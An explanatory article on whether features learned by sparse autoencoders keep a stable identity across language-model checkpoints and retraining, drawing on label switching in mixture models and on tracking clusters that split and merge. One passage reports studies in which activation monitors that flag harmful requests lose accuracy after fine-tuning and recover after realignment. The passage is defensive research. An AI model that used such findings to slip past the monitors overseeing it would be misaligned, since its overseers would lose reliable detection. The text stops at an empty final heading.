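# Whether learned features keep a stable identity across model checkpoints and retraining

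## What a learned feature is, and four ways two features can be the same

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still popular for experiments because it takes little compute to run, each list has 768 numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Developers start training with random weights, adjust them over many thousands of steps, and save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. The same sentence produces different activations at each checkpoint. So a researcher who finds what looks like a representation of percentages in one checkpoint, and something similar in the next, still has to show that the two are the same thing.

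*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. In practice, this structure is usually a direction. Single neurons would be easier to study, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

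### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary model that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. They also call it a dictionary, because it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries out of a large stock. Write $a(x)$ for the network's activation on token $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $m$ firing strengths, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $a(x)$:

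$$h(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a(x) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a(x) = D\,h(x) + b = \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(x)\,d_j + b.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero and lets none go negative. The vector $d_j$, column $j$ of the matrix $D$, is the direction that entry $j$ adds when it fires. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$L = \|a(x) - \hat a(x)\|^2 + \lambda\, S(h(x)).$$

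The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises firing. In the standard version, $S$ is the sum of the firing strengths. A popular variant, TopK, drops the firing penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries with 16,384 entries on GPT-2, of which at most 64 could fire on any one token.

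Every $d_j$ has length one. Barez and colleagues explain that without this constraint, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $h_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to compensate, without changing the output or gaining any real sparsity.

The loss rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction, so a dictionary entry may not correspond to anything the network uses, and the two need different names. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use "latent" for the learned pair $(h_j, d_j)$, a firing rule and a direction, and "feature" for the property of the network that a latent may or may not capture. Most of the literature uses the terms more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can mean a dictionary entry in one paper and a node in a circuit in another. This causes little confusion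 when there is one network and one dictionary, but once either changes, "the feature disappeared" could describe a change in the network or only in the dictionary.

### A latent's number means nothing

Latent 4,974 at one checkpoint is not necessarily the counterpart of latent 4,974 at the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain why in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Shuffling the rows of a trained dictionary's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way changes the numbering of the latents, but leaves the latents themselves and the function they compute unchanged. The loss is the same for every order, so the order that training produces depends on the random starting weights. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accordingly counts two dictionaries as equivalent when they agree up to the order and sign of their entries. Statisticians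 have long called this problem label switching.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that if someone trains a separate dictionary at each checkpoint, a latent at step 0 has no relationship to the latent with the same number at step 600. Any claim that a latent persisted therefore needs evidence other than a matching number.

### Four kinds of retraining, two sources of change

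"Retraining" can mean several different operations. Continued pretraining trains the network on more text with the same objective. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) studies this case, following latents from step 1,000 to step 143,000 of a training run. Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on a narrower task, on examples of good answers, or on a reward signal. Researchers can also retrain the whole network from scratch with the same architecture and data but a different seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights, so that the second network shares no history with the first. The smallest change is to retrain only the dictionary and keep the network as it is.

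That last operation is the natural control for the other three. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of an unchanged GPT-2, varying only the seed. On average, a latent in one dictionary had a counterpart pointing in nearly the same direction in about three quarters of the other 95. Paulo and Belrose applied a stricter test, which required the encoder and decoder weights to agree on the same partner. They found that two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. The models, dictionary sizes and tests all differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but in every case a good part of the dictionary changed even though the network did not.

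Suppose someone trains one dictionary at step 1,000 and another at step 2,000, and 40% of the latents in the first have no close partner in the second. If two dictionaries both trained on the step-1,000 network already leave 35% without a partner, little of the 40% can be attributed to changes in the network. The 35% is the noise floor, and a report of feature change is hard to interpret without it.

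Freezing the dictionary avoids this. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies published dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to fine-tuned versions of it without changing them, on the reasoning that any difference in firing must then reflect a real shift in the network. That is right, but a frozen dictionary can describe the new activations only in terms of its old directions. It has no latent for a new feature, and a feature that merely rotated may look as if it had faded. The fit also gets worse as the network moves further from the one the dictionary was trained on. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how Pythia-160M's output weights develop, a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint well but failed on early ones.

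### Four criteria of sameness

Researchers have compared a latent $j$ from one dictionary with a latent $k$ from another by direction, firing pattern, causal effect and verbal description. Suvorikova and colleagues define the first three comparisons precisely for two dictionaries trained at the same place in the same network. Their formulas also apply to two checkpoints if each latent is computed from its own checkpoint's activations on the same tokens.

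**Decoder direction.** Because the columns have length one, the cosine of the angle between them is just their inner product:

$$s_{dec}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k\rangle.$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose all count a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match. The cosine is easy to compute because it needs no text, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in both networks. Barez and colleagues warn that different checkpoints may organise their activations along different axes. The assumption has no support when a network is retrained from a new random start, and a raw cosine is then close to meaningless until someone aligns the two spaces.

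**Firing pattern.** Run both latents over a fixed set of tokens and compare how strongly they fire on each. With every sum taken over those tokens, the normalised co-activation is

$$\rho_{act}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}.$$

Co-activation runs from 0, when the two latents never fire together, to 1, when one's activation pattern is a constant multiple of the other's. Ordinary correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each latent's mean activation. The two scores are nearly equal for latents that fire rarely, but not for latents that fire often. For example, two unrelated latents that each fire with strength 1 on a random half of the tokens have a co-activation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0. Both scores compare activations token by token, so they are meaningful even between networks with nothing else in common, but they depend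 on the chosen texts.

**Causal effect.** Let $F$ be the rest of the network, from the activation to the output scores for each possible next token. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big),$$

and the causal similarity of two latents is the cosine between their changes, taken over all tokens at once:

$$s_{caus}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x e_j(x)\cdot e_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x \|e_j(x)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x \|e_k(x)\|^2}}.$$

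Two checkpoints with the same vocabulary have comparable outputs, so this score also still works when the axes change. It takes more compute than the others because removing each latent requires running the later layers again.

**Verbal description.** *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the procedure that the AI company Anthropic uses. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of the latent. It then uses only that description to predict how the latent will fire on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual firing. Two latents would count as the same if their descriptions agreed.

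In *Position*, a paper arguing for reproducible dictionaries, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries with better-aligned directions also had more similar descriptions. Paulo and Belrose give an example of a pair of features with a similarity of 0.97, where both descriptions concern adverbs of frequency such as "often". In another pair, with a similarity of 0.10, one description is about abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations and the other is about fragments inside longer words. They selected these pairs partly by description score, so the pairs illustrate the pattern but do not measure it. Descriptions are also coarse. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* notes that a dictionary can hold many latents that are each interpretable but not clearly distinct from one another. Two such latents could share a description while firing on different tokens.

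### Direction and firing pattern can disagree completely

Suvorikova and colleagues proved in November 2026 that direction and firing pattern place no constraint on each other, even when the dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't make one criterion a reliable proxy for the other. The proof uses two constructions, each with four tokens.

For the first, let the activations on the four tokens be (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), and give both latents the direction (1, 0). Latent $j$ fires with strengths 1, 2, 0, 0 and latent $k$ with strengths 0, 0, 3, 4, so their contributions add up to the right activation on every token. The decoder cosine is 1. The co-activation is 0 because each product $h_j h_k$ contains a zero. The causal similarity is also 0 because removing $j$ can change the output only on the first two tokens and removing $k$ only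 on the last two.

For the second, let the activations be (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Latent $j$ has the direction (1, 0), latent $k$ has the direction (0, 1), and both fire with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reconstruction is again exact. The cosine between the two directions is 0, and the co-activation is 30 divided by the square root of 30 × 30, which is 1.

Neither extreme is likely in this pure form within a single trained dictionary. The first requires a latent that stops firing as its input grows, and an encoder that applies a threshold to a weighted sum cannot produce one when all activations lie on one line. The second uses two latents where a single latent along the diagonal could do the same work with about 1.4 units of firing for every 2, so the sparsity penalty discourages it. These constraints don't apply between two checkpoints. An earlier network may represent a quantity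 along (1, 0) and a later one along (0, 1), each with one latent, so that the firing patterns are identical but the directions are perpendicular. A direction can also stay the same while the texts that activate it change.

Causal effect is tied to both of the others, though loosely. If the later layers act on small changes like a fixed matrix $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues show that causal similarity is a product:

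$$s_{caus}(j,k) \approx \rho_{act}(j,k)\cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

Two latents that never fire together therefore cannot have similar effects in this sense. Perpendicular latents can still have similar effects. In the second example, if the output depends only on the sum of the two coordinates, removing either latent lowers the output by the same amount on every token, so their causal similarity is 1.

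The formula also allows a worse case, in which two latents have similar directions but opposite effects. Suppose two latents with directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) fire together, and the later layers ignore the first coordinate. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, far above the usual threshold, but removing one pushes the output in exactly the opposite direction from removing the other. Real networks are less contrived than this, but a high cosine alone does not rule out opposite effects.

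### Carrying a label, a monitor or an edit to a new checkpoint

Researchers follow latents from checkpoint to checkpoint in three main ways. A warm start initializes each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's, so that latents keep their index numbers. Matching pairs the latents of separately trained dictionaries by a similarity score, often through a one-to-one assignment. Joint training fits one dictionary to the activations of several checkpoints at once. Each latent then has either a single direction throughout, as in Du and colleagues' work, or a separate direction for each checkpoint, as in a crosscoder.

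How much harm a wrong pairing does depends on what people want to carry over. A label describes where a latent fires, so it stays true only if the firing pattern stays the same. Labelling thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and Song and colleagues point out that without reliable counterparts, someone has to repeat it for every new dictionary. It is easier to copy the old labels across and never notice the errors.

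An edit depends on causal effect. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited networks' weights to insert or correct facts, then fine-tuned the networks on unrelated data. In the worst case, with 1,000 edits to Llama 2, the edits' success rate fell from 93.23% to 50.45%, though in a few settings it held steady or rose slightly. Edits to activations can also lose effect when moved between models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors, which are directions added to a network's activations, in this case to improve its mathematics, and swapped them between related models. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from the instruction-tuned model gave the base model 28% of the gain from its own vectors.

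A monitor is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to flag, for example, harmful requests. It depends on a feature's direction, because it keeps reading activations along the direction it learned. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on two open models, froze the monitors, and then updated the models. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered a monitor's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, did so in 43% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning in models that learned to refuse requests.

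The distinction that each failed monitor had learned to detect was generally still in the updated network, but along a different direction. Fresh monitors that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a targeted test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labelled examples, repaired all 111 stale monitors. Monitors are not latents, but the two cases are closely parallel.

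## Label switching in mixture models

Statisticians encountered the arbitrary numbering of learned components in mixture models, long before sparse autoencoders existed. A mixture model describes measurements as coming from $K$ groups when nobody recorded which group each measurement came from. In 1894 Karl Pearson fitted an early one, with two groups, to the ratio of forehead to body length in 1,000 crabs. W. F. R. Weldon, who had supplied the measurements, suspected that the crabs included two new subspecies.

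Each group, or component, has a weight $\pi_j$, which is its share of the measurements, and a distribution $f$ with its own parameters $\phi_j$, such as the mean and spread of a normal curve. The likelihood of $n$ measurements is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, f(x_i;\phi_j).$$

The number $j$ is only a position in the sum, so renumbering the components reorders the terms without changing any total. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) point out in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* that the likelihood is therefore identical for all $K!$ permutations, or 720 when there are six components.

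The arbitrary numbering of components does no harm in a single fit, but it causes problems when someone compares or averages several fits, as Bayesian statisticians routinely do. They draw thousands of parameter settings, with more plausible settings drawn more often given the data and their prior assumptions, and report averages over the draws. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw starts from the one before. If the prior assumptions treat all components alike, a sampler that explores thoroughly will keep swapping the components' numbers.

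### A mean of 2.5 for both groups

Take two groups of equal size, centred at 0 and 5, each with a spread of 1. Half of the sampler's draws have $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ near (0, 5) and the other half have it near (5, 0). The average of $\mu_1$ is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 5=2.5,$$

and the average of $\mu_2$ is the same. Neither group is centred at 2.5, which is in fact where measurements are scarcest between the two centres. The average probability of belonging to component 1 is one half for every measurement, so the output can't sort the data into groups either. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, called such answers "nonsensical". (This is Matthew Stephens, not Jasra's co-author.)

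The same thing happens with real data. Jasra and colleagues fitted two components to the heights of 454 plants of two types, and the raw averages of the two means were 13.824 and 13.819 centimetres.

Some averages remain meaningful when labels switch because they don't depend on how the components are numbered. Two examples are the estimated density of measurements at a given value and the probability that two particular measurements belong to the same group. Jasra and colleagues often use such quantities when they want only a clustering of the data. These quantities are less useful for describing a specific component, such as component 1.

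A sampler that never swaps labels gives sensible-looking means, but its labels may be stable only because it takes small steps. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 measurements from four groups centred at −3, 0, 3 and 6, and ran a common sampler for 150,000 steps. It found the four means but stayed in one of the 24 possible numberings of the groups. A second sampler, built to make larger moves, visited 22 of them. Other statisticians have called visiting all the numberings redundant, since they carry the same information. Jasra and colleagues reply that a sampler that cannot move between equivalent numberings may also miss a solution that differs in more than its numbering.

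### Sorting the components

The simplest fix is to renumber the components in each draw so that their means increase, $\mu_1<\mu_2<\dots<\mu_K$. This works for groups with means at 0 and 5, because the sampled mean of the lower group almost never exceeds that of the higher group.

Sorting components by their means goes wrong when two components have similar means but differ in something else, such as their spread. Suppose a narrow component has a mean of 22.5 in one draw and 22.9 in the next, while a wide one has means of 23.5 and 22.1. Their average means are 22.7 and 22.8. Sorting swaps their labels in the second draw, which changes the averages to 22.3 and 23.2 and makes the components appear further apart than they are.

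Jasra and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted six components to the velocities of 82 galaxies, in thousands of kilometres per second. They compared the sorted means with those from a relabelling algorithm, which they considered much closer to a correct numbering:

| Component | Mean after sorting | Mean after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 16.46 | 19.01 |
| 3 | 19.90 | 19.88 |
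| 4 | 22.21 | 22.71 |
| 5 | 25.62 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 34.84 | 32.92 |

Both columns add up to 127.1 because renumbering only moves values between components. But components 4 and 5 are more than 3 units apart after sorting, compared with 0.15 after relabelling.

According to *Bayesian Identification and Estimation of Growth Mixture Models*, sorting also depends on finding a parameter whose values differ enough between groups, and the method often fails. Jasra and colleagues consider a suitable constraint almost impossible to find when each item has several measurements. A decoder direction has hundreds of coordinates, and none is an obvious choice to sort by.

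### Relabelling algorithms

Stephens proposed choosing the numbering of each draw by its agreement with all the others. For draw $t$, let $p^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the probability that measurement $i$ belongs to component $j$. The algorithm looks for one permutation $\tau_t$ per draw and one shared table of probabilities $q_{ij}$ that together minimise

$$\sum_t\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p^{(t)}_{i\tau_t(j)}\log\frac{p^{(t)}_{i\tau_t(j)}}{q_{ij}}.$$

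This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the shared table describes each draw. The algorithm sets $q$ to the average of the draws under their current numbering, then renumbers each draw to fit $q$ as closely as possible. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose 60 of 100 draws in the two-group example put the group at 0 first and 40 put it second. For a measurement near 0, the shared table starts with a probability of about 0.6 for component 1. Each of the 40 draws fits the table better with its labels swapped, so the second step swaps them. The next table has probabilities near 1 and 0, and the averaged means are 0 and 5, the correct values.

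With a perfect 50–50 split, every entry of the first table would be one half, so no swap would improve the fit and the algorithm would stop where it began. Small differences between real draws will usually break the tie, but the result can still depend on the starting point because the algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local minimum. Jasra and colleagues therefore recommend running it from several widely separated starts.

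They also argue that relabelling is less neutral than it looks, because it amounts to imposing a constraint chosen using the data. On the crab data, Stephens's algorithm ended up ordering the two means, as sorting would have done. On the plant heights, it gave means of 13.747 and 13.897, with 80% of the weight on the first component. C. R. Rao's original analysis had put that share at 56.6%, though Jasra and colleagues had slightly perturbed the data. They don't attribute this result to the relabelling, because the two groups overlap so heavily that one component explains most of the data. Renumbering the components can't separate groups that the fit hasn't separated.

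*Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) describes relabelling after sampling as still the standard response to label switching, but objects that it does not ensure that the sampler explored properly.

### Aligning repeated runs to a reference

Population geneticists face a version of the problem that is closer to comparing dictionaries. They use programs such as Structure to divide individuals among $K$ genetic clusters, and they run each program many times on the same data because it involves random steps. Each run produces a table $Q$ with a row for each of the $C$ individuals and a column for each cluster. Each entry is the individual's share of membership in that cluster, so each row adds up to 1.

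Jakobsson and Rosenberg (2007), in *CLUMPP*, describe a program that lines these tables up. It keeps the first run's numbering as the reference and permutes the columns of the others to match. The similarity of two tables is

$$G(Q_1,Q_2)=1-\frac{\|Q_1-Q_2\|}{\sqrt{\|Q_1-W\|\,\|Q_2-W\|}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $W$ is a table with every entry equal to $1/K$, as if everyone belonged equally to every cluster. If two runs assign everyone to the same two equal groups but number the groups differently, $G$ is −1. After swapping the columns it is 1, the maximum.

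In Jakobsson and Rosenberg's example, a population has shares of 0.315, 0.002 and 0.683 in one run and 0.687, 0.002 and 0.310 in the other. Swapping the first and third columns of one run brings each of that population's shares within 0.005 of its value in the other run.

Finding the best alignment of $R$ runs with $K$ clusters each means searching $(K!)^{R-1}$ combinations. For ten runs with five clusters, that is about $5\times10^{18}$. CLUMPP therefore has a faster option that aligns one run at a time with those already fixed. The result can depend on the order of the runs, so Jakobsson and Rosenberg recommend trying at least 100 orders. Above roughly 15 clusters, even one run has too many permutations to search, so a third option pairs the two most similar columns, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining columns.

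### One-to-one assignment

That last procedure is greedy pairing, and it can miss the best match. Here are the similarities between three components of one run (A) and three of another (B):

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Greedy pairing matches A1 with B1 (0.90), then A3 with B3 (0.70), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.20), for a total of 1.80. Pairing A1 with B2 instead lowers A1's value by 0.10 but lets A2 pair with B1, which raises A2's value by 0.65. The total is then 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 2.35, the highest of the six possible assignments.

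Kuhn (1955), in *The Hungarian method for the assignment problem*, showed how to assign $n$ people to $n$ jobs so that the sum of their scores is as large as possible, without trying every permutation. The method gives each row of the score matrix a number $u_i$ and each column a number $v_j$, with $u_i+v_j$ at least as large as the entry where they cross. No assignment can then total more than the sum of all the $u$'s and $v$'s, so an assignment that reaches this bound must be the best.

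For the table above, the search starts with each row's largest entry, so $u=(0.90, 0.85, 0.70)$ and $v=(0,0,0)$. The bound is 2.45. Only A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B3 have entries equal to $u_i+v_j$, and the first two both use B1. Lowering $u_1$ and $u_2$ by 0.10 and raising $v_1$ by 0.10 reduces the bound to 2.35 and makes the A1–B2 entry equal to $u_1+v_2$. A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 now form a complete assignment that reaches the bound, so it is optimal.

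The name honours Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose results Kuhn used. Kuhn recounted that in 2005 François Ollivier found essentially the same algorithm in the papers of Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851.

Grün and Leisch (2008) use the method to renumber draws in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models under genuine multimodality*, and note that the number of steps grows with $K^3$. Matching two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each would take about 4.4 trillion steps, which is large but feasible.

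However, the method pairs every component. If A3 had a similarity of 0.10 with all three B components, the best assignment would still give it a partner. The pairing alone is therefore no evidence that two components are the same, so a researcher also has to check each pair's similarity. A one-to-one assignment also cannot record that one component became two.

### Solutions that no renumbering reconciles

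Two runs can differ in more than how they number their components. Suppose a model with only two components is fitted to three equal clumps of measurements, at 0, 5 and 10. One solution groups the first two clumps and has means of 2.5 and 10. Another groups the last two and has means of 0 and 7.5. By symmetry they fit equally well, but no permutation turns one into the other. The closest alignment pairs 2.5 with 0 and 10 with 7.5, and averaging the pairs gives 1.25 and 8.75, which describes neither solution. The highest value of CLUMPP's similarity measure $G$ under any permutation is about −0.15.

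Statisticians call this genuine multimodality. Grün and Leisch define a distribution over parameters as genuinely multimodal if it has two peaks, $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$, such that $\Theta_1\neq\tau(\Theta_2)$ for every permutation $\tau$. They found a case when fitting a three-component model to the galaxy data. The sampler moved to a different solution for about 1,000 of 5,000 draws, and two components swapped numbers between the draws before that stretch and the draws after it. Sorting would correct the swap but could not distinguish the two solutions. Ordinary relabelling algorithms can fail completely here because they assume all the draws are renumberings of one solution.

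One of their remedies treats every component of every draw as a separate item and sorts the items into more than $K$ clusters, never placing two components from the same draw in the same cluster. In the three-clump example, four clusters would form, around 0, 2.5, 7.5 and 10, and each draw's components would fall in either the first and third or the second and fourth. This also lets a component count as the same in two solutions that differ elsewhere, which is useful when most of a fit recurs. In population genetics, *Clumppling 2.0* presents a newer alignment program that groups runs by solution and shows each group separately.

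A low matching score before alignment does not show that two solutions differ, since label switching alone can produce a $G$ of −1. A low score after the best permutation indicates that the solutions do differ, because solutions that differed only in their numbering would then score 1. This holds only if the search found the best permutation. In the three-by-three table, greedy pairing gives an average similarity of 0.60, although another pairing gives 0.78.

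The score cannot show why the solutions differ. Jakobsson and Rosenberg suggest that the algorithm may have searched badly or that the data may support several explanations about equally well. Comparing how well the runs fit can help, since a run that fits clearly worse probably got stuck, but the two solutions for the three clumps would fit about equally well. The data also change between two checkpoints of a network, so a low score could mean either that the network changed or that the second fit found a solution the first checkpoint would also have allowed.

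## Tracking clusters that split and merge

Researchers who track clusters over time group the same people or documents again at each time step, then work out which old groups the new ones came from. They want to record splits and merges, which a one-to-one matching between old and new groups cannot represent.

Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, listed six events in the life of a group: birth, death, growth, contraction, merging and splitting. Cazabet and Rossetti (2019), in *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks*, add continuation, when a group stays as it was, and resurgence, when a group vanishes and later comes back. They also describe a way to draw these histories, the event graph. Each group at each step is a point, and an arrow runs from an earlier group to any later group that continues it. Counting arrows then gives the main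 events:

| Event | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Birth | None arrive from an earlier group |
| Death | None leave for a later group |
| Survival | One arrow joins two groups that have no others between those steps |
| Split | Two or more leave the earlier group |
| Merge | Two or more arrive at the later group |

An event graph does not determine which part of a divided group is the original, but giving each group a permanent label requires a decision whenever groups split or merge. When two groups merge, either both labels end and a new one begins, or one group keeps its label and the other's disappears. Cazabet and Rossetti point out that both choices lose information. Splits have the same problem. *A time resolved clustering method revealing longterm structures* (2019) notes that under some rules, the original group disappears when it divides.

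### MONIC: survival first, then size and spread

To decide where the arrows go, most trackers count shared members. MONIC, a framework from 2006 whose name is short for "monitoring clusters", is an influential example. Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2013), in *MONIC and Followups on Modeling and Monitoring Cluster Transitions*, explain that they treat a cluster simply as the set of items in it, so the method works with any clustering algorithm. The overlap of an old cluster $X$ with a new cluster $Y$ counts only items that are present at both times. If $U$ is the set of items present at the later time and all of them count equally, then

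$$\text{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cap U|}.$$

Suppose a cluster had 100 customers, 20 have since closed their accounts, and 60 are now in $Y$. The overlap is 60/80, or 0.75, because the 20 closed accounts do not count against the cluster's survival.

MONIC uses a survival threshold $\tau$ and a lower split threshold $\tau_{split}$, and works through the old clusters in this order:

1. If some new cluster holds at least a share $\tau$ of $X$, then $X$ survives in it. If the same new cluster also qualifies for another old cluster, it has absorbed both.
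2. If no new cluster reaches $\tau$, but several each hold at least $\tau_{split}$ of $X$ and together hold at least $\tau$, then $X$ has split.
3. If neither applies, $X$ has disappeared.
4. Any new cluster that none of these steps accounts for has newly emerged.
5. For survivors only, MONIC then checks for changes in size, compactness and location.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues call a cluster's fate an external transition and a change in its properties an internal one. A cluster can double in size or move a long way and still survive. By analogy, a latent that fires on the same tokens but has rotated to a new direction would have survived with an internal change.

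The user chooses the thresholds. *Package ‘clusTransition’* (Atif, 2021), an implementation for the statistics language R, sets the defaults at 0.7 for survival and 0.3 for a split.

### A group of 100 becomes 60 and 40

MONIC's overlap has a blind spot. A cluster of 100 that disappears into a cluster of 10,000 has an overlap of 1. Greene, Doyle and Cunningham (2011), in *Tracking the Evolution of Communities in Dynamic Social Networks*, instead use the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the shared members by everyone in either group:

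$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}.$$

This gives 0.01 in the same case. Greene and colleagues link every pair whose score exceeds a threshold $\theta$, rather than using the Hungarian method, so a group can have several predecessors and successors.

Now let a group of 100 divide into groups of 60 and 40, with nobody joining or leaving. The Jaccard scores are 60/100 and 40/100. With $\theta=0.5$, only the group of 60 continues the original. The group of 40 counts as a birth, although every one of its members came from the old group. With $\theta=0.3$, both links pass and the same change is a split. Other rules give other answers:

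| Rule | Reported event |
|---|---|
| Jaccard above 0.7 | One death and two births |
| Jaccard above 0.5 | One survivor (60) and one birth (40) |
| Jaccard above 0.3 | A split |
| MONIC, survival at 0.5 | One survivor (60) and one new cluster (40) |
| MONIC, survival at 0.7 and split at 0.3 | A split |
| Shared members divided by the smaller group's size, any threshold below 1 | A split |

The memberships are the same in every row, so a count of splits or births means little without the rule that produced it. Results on real data can be just as sensitive to the rule. Greene and colleagues tracked groups among about four million mobile phone subscribers over six four-week periods. At a threshold of 0.2, 46.4% of the histories they found covered at least two periods, compared with 9.7% at a threshold of 0.5.

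One way to avoid a sharp cutoff is to give each event a weight. Failla, Cazabet and colleagues (2024), in *Describing group evolution in temporal data using multi-faceted events*, score three properties of a change. Looking forward in time, unicity $U$ is the difference between the two largest shares of the old group, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Identity $I$ is 1 here because the new groups contain nobody from elsewhere. Outflow $O$, the share of members who left the data, is 0. The weights are

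$$\text{split}=(1-U)\,I\,(1-O)=0.8,\qquad \text{continuation}=U\,I\,(1-O)=0.2.$$

A 90/10 split would reverse the two weights. No particular size causes an abrupt change, which seems to describe gradual change better.

### A group can replace all its members

Palla and colleagues studied which groups last among more than 30,000 scientists linked by joint papers over 142 months, and among more than four million phone customers linked by calls over a year. Their method finds sets of $k$ people who are all linked to one another, then joins sets that differ by one person. To match groups across two consecutive time steps, they pool the links from both steps and apply the same method to the pooled network. Adding links can only enlarge or merge existing groups, so every group from either step lies inside exactly one pooled group.

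If a pooled group contains one group from each step, Palla and colleagues match those two groups. If it contains more, they pair the groups in descending order of Jaccard overlap. In the example above, the group of 60 would inherit the original group's identity. *Community Evolution* (2016) criticises the method for having no rule for ties and for working with only one grouping algorithm.

Small groups lasted longest when their membership barely changed. One had a core of three co-authors who stayed together for 52 months. Large groups lasted longest when their members kept changing, and one large group with stable membership broke up after four time steps. Palla and colleagues compare the lasting large groups to schools and companies, which outlast any individual's membership. These are correlations, so they don't show that turnover makes large groups last longer. The lifetime analysis also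 left out groups that still existed when the data ended, which probably removed some of the longest-lived ones.

A tracker that compares only neighbouring steps can treat a group as the same even after all its members have been replaced. If a group of 100 people replaces five original members at every step, each link has a Jaccard score of 95/105, or about 0.90, yet after 20 steps none of the original members remain. Cazabet and Rossetti compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one. If the original 100 people later form a group elsewhere, step-by-step matching still gives the old identity to the group that replaced them, while a method that compares distant steps directly will favour the reunited group. A chain of latents with a strong match at every checkpoint can drift in the same way, so claiming that the last latent is the same feature as the first requires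 comparing those two directly.

### Groups that vanish and return

Suppose a group appears at steps 1 and 2, is missing at steps 3 and 4, and returns at step 5 with the same members. MONIC compares only consecutive steps, so it reports a disappearance and then a new cluster. *Group Evolution Discovery in Social Networks* (2013) explicitly treats this case the same way, as one group dissolving and another forming.

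Greene and colleagues keep the last observed version of each group, which they call its front, and compare new groups with all the fronts. They count a group as dead only after it goes unobserved for $d$ consecutive steps. They used $d=3$, which lets the group in this example continue after its two-step absence. A larger $d$ allows more returning groups to be recognized, but it delays every report of a death and gives a new group more old ones to match by accident.

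The gap may be real, because the members stopped meeting, or it may appear only because the clustering algorithm missed them. Researchers cannot tell which happened from membership lists alone. The births and deaths of latents are uncertain in the same way when researchers train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint.

### Trading fit for smoothness

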